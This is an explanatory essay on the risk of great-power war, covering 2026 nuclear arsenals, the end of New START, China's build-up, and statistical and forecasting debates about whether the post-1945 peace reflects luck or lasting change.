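# The risk of war between great powers under new technology, and what nuclear deterrence shows about it

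## Great powers, deterrence and the nuclear situation in 2026

A great power is a state with the military and economic strength to contest the others anywhere that matters to it. In 2026 the term usually covers the United States, China and Russia. A great-power war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of at least two such states. The two world wars were great-power wars, and they killed tens of millions of people. No war on that scale has happened since 1945. The strongest states have held nuclear weapons over the same period, and most explanations for the absence of such a war include those weapons, though scholars disagree about how much they contributed.

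New technology could lengthen that gap or end it. A transformative technology, here, is one that affects power and warfare about as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main candidate today, and nuclear weapons are the best-documented case from the past.

### What counts as a great-power war

Nuclear weapons alone do not make a country a great power. North Korea has about 60 warheads but little ability to fight far from the Korean Peninsula. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but their brief conflict in May 2025 was not a great-power war. Russia's war in Ukraine is much larger, but Russia is the only great power whose army is fighting in it.

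The Korean War of 1950–53 is harder to classify. American and Chinese troops fought each other from late 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, and more than 33,000 Americans and well over 100,000 Chinese died. The fighting was sustained, but it is less clear that China was a great power. Its Communist government was a year old and had little heavy industry, hardly any navy and no nuclear weapons. It could hold the United States to a draw in neighbouring Korea but not in the Taiwan Strait, which mattered to it at least as much. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the strait in June 1950, and Beijing shelved its plan to invade Taiwan. On a strict reading of "anywhere that matters to it", China in 1950 was not a great power.

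The Korean War could also count as a great-power war because of the Soviet Union, which was certainly a great power. Soviet pilots, flying in secret under Chinese and North Korean markings, fought American pilots over Korea for more than two years. On balance, Korea probably counts, as a borderline case. Including it moves the end of the last great-power war from 1945 to 1953 and shortens the peace from 81 years to 73. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the atomic bomb by 1950, so anyone who credits the bomb with preventing every great-power war has to exclude Korea or explain why the bomb didn't prevent it.

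### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means preventing an attack, either by threatening to harm the attacker more than the attack is worth (deterrence by punishment) or by convincing it that the attack would fail (deterrence by denial). Mines and anti-ship missiles around Taiwan, for example, could deter by denial if they persuaded Beijing that an invasion fleet would never reach the beach. Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on punishment, because no existing defence can stop a large missile attack, and a state under such an attack can do little except retaliate.

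A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It requires counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A state has second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a nuclear attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return, which leaves its enemy little to gain from attacking.

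To protect that ability, states base their weapons in different ways. Silos, hardened underground shafts, hold long-range missiles that crews can launch within minutes, but silos cannot move and satellites can find them. Mobile launchers carry missiles by road and survive by hiding. Submarines are the hardest to find, and Britain, which for now relies on them alone, keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Bombers are slow, so a government can recall them, but they are exposed on the ground. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that the fleet fell from around 67 aircraft to about 60.

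None of these weapons is useful without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect a launch, decide on a response and send the order. An attacker who cannot find the submarines might instead try to cut them off from the people who command them.

### Stability, and two reasons to attack first

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target, can undermine it. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker needs 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, twice as many as it has. If every missile carries ten, the attacker needs to fire only 20, which leaves it with 80 missiles and its rival with none. Even if both governments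 want peace, each may fear that the other will strike first. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders in this position may feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. Russia and the United States have long cited the danger of a first strike as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert, and China is now developing a similar posture.

Arms-race stability, which concerns the years between crises, exists when neither side sees a reason to enlarge its forces in response to the other's buildup. It is lacking today. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), advocates of a larger American deployment justify it as a reaction to China's. A state can have one kind of stability without the other. A treaty that froze both rivals in the example at 100 ten-warhead missiles would stop the arms race but would not reduce the temptation to strike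 first.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, a judgment that depends on forecasts of power over years. Israel acted on this reasoning in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid before the reactor had begun to operate. A state starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to strike, a judgment that depends on warning and may be made within hours. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.

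### Nine arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Most of them publish little or nothing about how many, so outsiders estimate the numbers from satellite images, official statements and estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has made. The figures below are for early 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists maintains and has since updated. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile adds warheads that the armed forces hold in storage, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

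| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | few, if any | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

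The figure for deployed American warheads includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert.

The number of nuclear warheads available for use is rising, although the world total is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300 and still falling. The current decline comes entirely from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that combined military stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads in January 2026 than a year earlier, though part of the rise in their Russian estimate reflects new information rather than new weapons.

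### China's build-up and the third large nuclear power

Russia and the United States have had by far the largest nuclear arsenals for most of the nuclear age, and they still hold about 83 per cent of usable warheads. But China has roughly tripled its stockpile since 2020, when the Pentagon put it in the low 200s. It has built three large fields of missile silos in the north, fitted its submarines with longer-range missiles and given some bombers a nuclear role again. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads.

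How far the expansion will go is uncertain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues observe in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that this projection appears simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, and that earlier American forecasts have been badly wrong, including one from 1984 that China would pass 800 warheads by 1994. Even the present figure of 620 involves some guesswork. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and outsiders do not know how many of those silos hold armed missiles. China probably has enough plutonium and uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but going far beyond that would require new production. Two reactors under construction in Fujian province could supply the plutonium, though China insists that they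 are for civilian use.

The purpose of China's build-up is also disputed. Senior American officials have said that China wants to match the United States, while Chinese officials call the Pentagon's reports exaggerated. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda interpret the few warheads it may now deploy, and the early-warning system it is developing, as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability, and a state that feared a disarming strike would do much the same.

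China's arsenal is too small to make it a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia, although some analysts, including Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, already describe the three as peers. As Kristensen and colleagues point out, even the highest American projection, 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, is less than half the present US stockpile. It is safer to call them three large nuclear powers, which still face a problem that two did not. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but no numbers above zero satisfy all three if Russia and China each want as many warheads as the United States, and the United States wants as many as both of them together. If the United States has 1,000, each rival wants 1,000, so the United States wants 2,000, and then each rival wants 2,000. The buildup stops only if at least one government stops setting its target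 this way, for instance because it decides that a force able to survive an attack and retaliate is sufficient whatever the others have.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. It had been in force since February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

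Russia offered in September 2025 to respect New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Washington had not replied when the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The American government says it wants a new kind of agreement that includes China. China has traditionally held that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first.

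Both countries can now add warheads to their existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles. The United States holds about 1,930 warheads in reserve. SIPRI expects deployments on both sides to rise in the coming years. The arsenals have also become harder to track, because Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging public data under the treaty in 2023, and its expiry has removed the obligation to resume.

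The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of its kind. They repeated the statement, which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. It also notes a small opening in Xi Jinping's own remarks, which left out the usual demand that the others cut first. The promise of dialogue is weak evidence of change, since the same three states, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

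### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and France

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 member states. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear-armed members commit to pursuing disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years. The review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

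The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) traces the final breakdown to a dispute over a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States accused Iran of holding the conference hostage. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had just attacked it. The chair had already cut a great deal from the text to try to reach agreement, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but the failure of a draft that required so little of the nuclear-armed states suggests that the members now agree on very little beyond the treaty itself.

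France had moved in the other direction two months earlier. On 2 March 2026, at the Île-Longue submarine base, President Macron announced the country's first increase in warheads since 1992, as CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) recounts. He presented it as part of a doctrine of "forward deterrence", under which French weapons would do more to protect other European states now that those states doubt the American commitment to defend them. France was already discussing the idea with Germany and Britain. Britain had raised the ceiling on its own stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021. Macron also ended France's practice of publishing the size of its arsenal, so outside analysts will have to estimate how far it grows beyond the current 290 or so warheads.

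## How often great powers fight, and how large their wars become

The strongest states have not fought each other for 81 years, or for 73 if the Korean War counts as a great-power war. The risk may have fallen, but such wars were rare even before 1945, so several decades could have passed without one by chance, even if the risk had not changed.

### Counting great-power wars

Most counts of great-power wars start from a list by the political scientist Jack Levy that begins in 1495. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used it to find that there were, on average, about two great-power wars a century before the twentieth century. Stephen Clare, who researches the risk of such wars, applies the same rate to the last few centuries and treats it as a 2 per cent chance of a great-power war in any given year.

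Suppose that the risk never changes and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. Each year then has a 98 per cent chance of passing without a great-power war. The chance of a whole run of quiet years is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each year:

- since 1945: 0.98^81 ≈ 0.19
- since 1953: 0.98^73 ≈ 0.23

Even if the risk of war between great powers stayed at 2 per cent a year after 1945, the world had about a one-in-five chance of a peace this long. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The peace would have to last 148 years, until 2093, to meet that standard.

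The rate of great-power war depends heavily on which wars are counted. Levy's list has about 60 wars with great powers on both sides, most of them before 1800, which is far more than two a century. Two a century roughly fits the general wars, those that drew in most of the great powers of their day, such as the Thirty Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. Counting any sustained fighting between two great powers gives a higher rate. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, France fought Austria in 1859, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. With the two world wars, that makes six between 1815 and 1945, or 4.6 per cent a year. This figure leaves out the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which established Japan as a great power. At 4.6 per cent a year, the probability of going 81 years without such a war would be about 2 per cent, and of going 73 years about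 3 per cent.

The Korean War was not a general war, so it belongs only in the count of all great-power wars. The peace since the last general war has lasted 81 years. The earlier risk of such a war was 2 per cent a year, so luck is a reasonable explanation. Counting all great-power wars shortens the peace to 73 years and raises the earlier risk to 4.6 per cent a year, which makes luck a poor explanation.

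The broader count probably exaggerates how improbable the peace is, because great-power wars come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than the formula implies. Four of the six wars began between 1853 and 1870. There were no great-power wars in the 38 years before that cluster or, leaving aside the Russo-Japanese War, in the 43 years after it. The present gap is still much longer than either of those.

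### Weighing luck against a real change

Clare combines the two explanations in a single forecast. The constant risk hypothesis is that the chance of a great-power war remains 2 per cent a year. The durable peace hypothesis is that something after the Second World War made such wars less likely. The usual candidates are nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions. Clare assumes that under durable peace the risk fell by 80 per cent, to 0.4 per cent a year.

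He starts with priors, the probabilities he would give each hypothesis if he did not know how long the peace had lasted. He gives 65 per cent to constant risk, mainly because states still compete without a world government above them, and 35 per cent to durable peace. Then he updates on the 77 quiet years from 1945 to 2022, using Bayes' rule:

1. Under constant risk, 77 quiet years had a probability of 21 per cent. Under durable peace they had a probability of 73 per cent.
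2. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 0.14 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26 for durable peace.
3. Rescaling these so that they add up to 100 per cent gives about 35 per cent for constant risk and 65 per cent for durable peace.
4. Over the 77 years to 2100, the chance of at least one great-power war is 79 per cent under constant risk and 27 per cent under durable peace. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives about 45 per cent.

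Four more years of peace have changed the estimate little. With 81 years of peace so far and 74 years left until 2100, the same model gives about 43 per cent. It gives 44 per cent if the peace began in 1953, which fits better with Clare's view that Korea was the last great-power war. As the table shows, his assumptions affect the result much more than the start date does. Every row uses 81 years of peace so far and 74 years to come.

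| Assumptions | Probability of constant risk after updating | Chance of a great-power war before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's own | 33% | 43% |
| Prior of 80% on constant risk | 52% | 53% |
| Prior of 40% on constant risk | 15% | 34% |
| Durable peace means 0.1% a year | 28% | 27% |
| Durable peace means 1% a year | 45% | 64% |
| Constant risk is 4.6% a year, durable peace 0.4% | 5% | 29% |
| Constant risk is 4.6% a year, durable peace 0.9% | 8% | 53% |

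Clare tried priors of 80 and 40 per cent and thought the resulting range was probably too narrow. The run of years without a great-power war is only about 3.7 times as likely under durable peace as under constant risk, so someone who began nearly certain of either hypothesis would remain so.

The assumed risk under durable peace affects the estimates even more than the priors do, and the evidence for it is thinner. Eighty-one years without a war would be expected if the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, and unsurprising if it were 1 per cent. The last two rows both start from the broader count of past wars, and in both the risk has almost certainly fallen. Their estimates for the rest of the century still differ by 24 percentage points, because one is based on a fall to 0.4 per cent a year and the other on a fall of 80 per cent.

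Five members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, reviewed Clare's estimate and put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5 per cent, or about 0.35 per cent a year. That is slightly below the annual risk Clare would have estimated if he had assumed durable peace and given no weight to constant risk.

### The size of wars and the power law

Wars vary in size far more than most things people count. The Correlates of War dataset, which most researchers in this field use, includes wars between states that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths (deaths of military personnel in combat). The Second World War caused 16.6 million, more than 16,000 times as many as the smallest war on the list.

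In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars begin at random at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the data were consistent with both claims.

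Under a power law, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α, where a larger α means large wars are rarer. Clauset, a computer scientist, estimates α at 1.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of wars with more than x deaths is then proportional to x^−0.53, so each tenfold increase in x reduces that share by about 70 per cent. For example, wars with more than a million deaths should be about 30 per cent as common as wars with more than 100,000.

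Wars vary in size far more than people vary in height, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Clauset imagines an America where heights follow a power law but the average stays at 1.7 metres. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants had died out. Similarly, a few decades of small wars are weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

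With an exponent below 2, the distribution also has no finite average. The average size of the wars so far never settles at a stable value, because one new war can be larger than all the earlier ones combined. In reality the world's population limits how large a war can be, but the data are little help in estimating the size, below that limit, at which wars become rarer than the power law predicts.

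### Whether the long peace is unusual

Clauset next asked whether the period since the Second World War stands out. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years, which is about half the earlier rate.

To test whether chance could explain this, he simulated histories in which the risk never changes. He kept the starting date of each of the 95 wars and gave it a size drawn at random from the historical list, so a single history could contain several wars as large as the Second World War. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–39, when ten large wars began.

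This test favours luck as an explanation because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated record, whereas scholars had reasons to look specifically at the period after 1945, including the atomic bomb. If large wars occur at a constant average rate, 24 in 181 years implies between eight and nine in any chosen 64-year period, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is about 15 per cent. That makes luck a much less plausible explanation than the 62 per cent figure did, but the result is still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

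Clauset also estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or a little under 0.6 per cent a year. That figure depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 wars in the data to reach that size. The world has had about 52 wars between states per century, and if each has a 1-in-95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one in a century is 42 per cent. The estimate would be far lower if the data did not include the Second World War, and far higher if they included another war of that size.

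Clauset estimated how long the post-war peace would have to continue before luck became an implausible explanation for it. He extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future and compared it with simulated histories. The difference became statistically significant about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would have become significant a few decades sooner, but the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

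Clauset argues that the process that produces wars may have changed, but cannot have changed dramatically. He finds this stability mysterious, given how much population, commerce and weapons changed over the 180 years he studied. One explanation he suggests is that war became rarer among the European powers while it became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

If that is right, data on all wars could hide a real change among great powers. At a rate of two great-power wars and about 50 wars of all kinds per century, great-power wars make up only 4 per cent of the total, so the overall count would barely change if they stopped altogether.

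### Extrapolating to wars larger than any so far

Braumoeller reached a bleaker conclusion from the same dataset. He found that the rate at which conflicts begin fell at the end of the Cold War, but he found no long-term decline in how often wars occur or how deadly they are. *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), published by his research centre, the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, reports his estimate of a 13 per cent chance that within 100 years a war will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. The estimate assumes that the world continues to have 50 wars a century.

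He also estimated how intense a war might become once it has passed 1,000 battle deaths, measuring intensity as battle deaths divided by the population of the countries that fought. Such a war has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming as intense as the Iraq war of 1990–91, a 2 per cent chance of matching the First World War, and a 1 per cent chance of surpassing every international war of the past two centuries. A war between small states can rank very high on this measure. The most intense war since 1816 was the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which was not a great-power war and may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people.

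Braumoeller attributes large wars to ordinary decisions. Leaders do not like to lose, so they commit a little more at each stage, and each step can look sensible when they take it. On this view, the world wars had no special kind of cause and became so large because nobody managed to stop them early.

That account is plausible for many wars, but it leaves out who is fighting. Braumoeller's model draws the size of each war from the same distribution, so a border clash between Belize and Guatemala has the same chance of growing into a catastrophe as one between China and India. Clare objects that it clearly matters who the combatants are. Nuclear-armed states also seem to take more care than others to stop small clashes from growing.

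The calculation is least reliable for the largest wars. Under Braumoeller's fitted distribution, any new war has a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths, roughly everyone alive. Clare used similar figures, but allowed for the possibility of a durable peace, to estimate an 8 per cent chance before 2100 of a war with twice the battle deaths of the Second World War, and about a 1 per cent chance of one that causes human extinction. The Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent because they doubted that the model holds for wars that large.

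Their doubt seems reasonable, since eight billion is almost 500 times the battle deaths of the largest war in the data. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are already rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many fronts and allies at once. Neither limit would do much to contain a nuclear exchange that is over in hours. The record contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a curve fitted to it could overstate or understate how likely the largest wars are.

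### The case that war has declined

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, challenges the data and methods behind these conclusions. Their main objection to the Correlates of War data is that, before 1920, it counts a political community as a state only if Britain and France had recognised it. The dataset therefore records no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. It also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars. These choices make the nineteenth century look calmer than it was, which makes any later decline in war harder to see.

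Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall, covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the belligerents had diplomatic recognition. About 1.34 wars a year began between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the 61 years from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000.

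The evidence for a slowdown after 1950 is weaker for larger wars. At the old rate, there would have been about 40 wars above the median of 4,178 deaths in that period, but there were 28. Chance would produce such a shortfall about 3 per cent of the time. For the deadliest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a slowdown. Their data contain four wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths after 1950, seven between 1900 and 1950, and three in the whole nineteenth century.

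They argue that a test on so few wars would probably miss a real decline. For wars above the median size, their method has less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent drop in the rate, and for larger and rarer wars the chance is lower still. This is a fair defence, but it shows only that a decline could exist. A great-power war would almost certainly be among the deadliest quarter of wars, so the strong result for wars in general is little evidence about wars between great powers.

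Adjusting for population strengthens the case for decline. When Spagat and colleagues measure wars by deaths per 100,000 people in the world, they find a slowdown even among wars that would kill hundreds of thousands at today's population. Clauset rejects this adjustment, pointing out that it amounts to assuming a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Deaths per head show how much danger an average person faces, but raw numbers are the better guide to whether governments have become less willing to fight large wars.

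Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure of a war's size. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that part of their apparent decline reflects better military medicine, which has turned many deaths into injuries. Spagat and colleagues accept the effect but count the saved lives as part of the decline. They add that battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. Including deaths from disease would make older wars look deadlier.

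### Why the exponent is so hard to pin down

Spagat and colleagues also accept the Correlates of War data for the sake of argument and dispute the statistical analysis. In an appendix, they estimate an exponent of 1.51, close to Clauset's 1.53, but find that other long-tailed curves fit the data about as well or better. A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls away faster than a power law's, fits the large wars about as well. Across wars of all sizes, the generalised gamma distribution fits best and the power law ranks eleventh. Clauset himself, with Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, had reported in 2009 that a log-normal was also plausible for war deaths.

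The choice of curve hardly matters within the range of past war sizes, because all the curves pass close to the same points. They diverge beyond that range, where nearly all of the risk of a war larger than the Second World War lies.

Even if war sizes did follow a power law, comparing the exponents before and after the Second World War could also miss a real change. Clauset and Braumoeller both base their case for continuity partly on finding no significant difference between the two. Spagat and colleagues tested how easily such a comparison could go wrong. They generated 200 artificial samples of 50 wars for each of several known exponents, then estimated the exponent from each sample alone. When the true value was 1.7, the estimate was below 1.6 in 15 per cent of cases, and a researcher who got such a result would probably report no difference from 1.53. The real post-war sample is even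 smaller, with 47 wars, of which only 17 are large enough for the power law to apply.

They might miss a large difference. In the simulated data, wars with more than 100,000 deaths were 2.4 times as frequent with an exponent of 1.5 as with 1.7. Wars with more than a million deaths were 4 times as frequent, and those with more than ten million were 8.7 times as frequent. The last figure is partly noise, because so few simulated wars were that large, and the power-law formula gives 6.3. By either figure, the risk of a war that large could have fallen by more than four-fifths after 1945 without the change showing clearly in the data.

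If the data cannot show a large fall in the risk, they cannot show a large rise either. The finding of no significant change is therefore only weak evidence for Braumoeller's warning, and it gives no reason to be confident that the danger has passed.

### Studies that find a turning point

Other researchers have searched for the date of a change instead of choosing one in advance. A change-point analysis tests, for each year, whether the wars before and after it differ by more than chance would explain. Spagat and colleagues review several such studies, all from 2020. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård found 1950 to be the best candidate for a downward shift. Brennen Fagan and colleagues also identified 1950, along with 1910 and possibly the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s.

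The conclusions of two related studies are more tentative. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel tested only 1945 and 1950 as dates for a shift, and found one at 1950 only when they measured deaths relative to world population. In a study of his own, van Weezel estimated a probability of at least 66 per cent that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947.

These studies relied on Correlates of War data, in some cases with additions, so the quality of the data cannot explain the whole disagreement with Clauset. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Clauset asked whether a quiet period like this one could arise by chance if the risk of war had not changed, and found that it could. The change-point studies asked whether two different periods describe the record better than one, and on the whole they do, so the two answers can both be right. Fagan's results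 are still a reason for caution, because they also include possible changes in 1910 and perhaps the 1930s, which suggests that the risk shifts repeatedly and could shift again.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb made an earlier, influential case for scepticism in 2016, arguing that war deaths have such a heavy tail that a few quiet decades reveal almost nothing about the underlying risk. Their dataset is not public, so other researchers cannot check their result the way they can check Clauset's. Cirillo and Taleb also did not look for change points.

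This work makes it likely that conventional wars in general have become less frequent since about 1950, but we don't know whether the largest wars have too. Spagat and colleagues expect the next few decades to resemble 1951–2011 more than 1800–1950, though they allow that the war in Ukraine or another upheaval may already have reversed the trend.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider China's military build-up or a crisis over Taiwan, which statistics of past wars do not reflect, but they have to rely on judgement. They also have to say what they mean by a world war, because neither international law nor conflict research has an agreed definition (Muggah 2026, *Has World War III Already Begun?*).

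The best-known running forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities submitted by its users. In September 2026, its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* had about 3,300 forecasters and a combined probability of 22 per cent, down from 25 per cent in June. The September figure amounts to a risk of about 1 per cent a year.

Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, uses the Metaculus definition. The war must kill at least ten million people, soldiers or civilians. The countries involved must also account for at least 30 per cent of world economic output, adjusted for price differences, or at least half of the world's population. A country counts as involved if it suffers or directly inflicts at least 1,000 combat deaths.

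This is a different event from a great-power war. The United States and China together pass the economic threshold, so a war between them would count if it killed enough people. A war between only the United States and Russia would not count, because together they produce less than a fifth of world output, but a war between Russia and all of NATO would pass the economic threshold. A naval war over Taiwan that killed 50,000 people would be a great-power war but would fall far short of ten million deaths.

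The definition therefore makes Metaculus's 22 per cent more pessimistic than it looks. If the same annual risk lasted until 2100, the chance of such a war would be about 54 per cent. Clare's model gives 43 per cent for a great-power war of any size, and most such wars would presumably be smaller. But the Metaculus figure is close to what Clauset's power law implies. If a war kills as many civilians as soldiers, ten million deaths means five million battle deaths, and with his exponent the chance that a war between states at least that large begins in a given year is about 0.9 per cent. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the power-law figure covers wars between any states, whatever their share of the world economy.

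The forecast probability of conflict is much higher when the threshold for counting it is lower. Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) appeared alongside a forecast of a 49 per cent chance that fighting between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. Most clashes on that scale would not become sustained wars. In October 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021) was a decline of 4.2 per cent, or roughly 350 million people at today's population, but only 27 forecasters contributed.

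For its report *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 foreign-policy specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected a world war, described in the survey as a multifront conflict among great powers, within ten years. Of those, 43 per cent thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 per cent in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East. Seventy per cent of all respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, up from 50 per cent two years earlier.

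The 40 per cent is the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability of a world war. Someone who thinks a war slightly more likely than not gives the same answer as someone who is certain. If every expert believed the chance was 40 per cent, and each answered according to what seemed more likely, nobody would say yes. The respondents also came from the Atlantic Council's network, and about half were American. Opinion in that network can change quickly. In one year, the share expecting no use of nuclear weapons in the coming decade rose from 52 to 78 per cent.

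### How well experts see decades ahead

Very few forecasts about world politics have been scored after 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports on some that were. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' predictions, asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation.

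Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Experts did clearly better than the others on nuclear proliferation, averaging 0.034 against 0.057, but expertise made no measurable difference on borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

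Great-power war probably has more in common with the border questions. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can read, such as enrichment plants and reactors, whereas a single decision to invade can move a border. Tetlock and colleagues do not test this explanation, though, and their samples were tiny. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were proliferation experts, and nine of the 34 in 1997 were experts on borders. The answer scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3 per cent chance had to answer zero. About 65 per cent of answers were zero.

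If a forecaster confuses a 0.4 per cent annual risk of war with a 1 per cent risk, the mistake will be hard to detect within a lifetime, even though the chance of war over 74 years is 26 per cent at the lower rate and 52 per cent at the higher. People also tend to underestimate how quickly a small annual risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, which becomes 63 per cent over a century, and note that some forecasters put the risk over the century at 1 per cent too.

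Whether the crowd on Metaculus avoids these errors is unknown. The site opened in 2015, so none of its 25-year forecasts has come due.

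## Why a shift in power can lead to war

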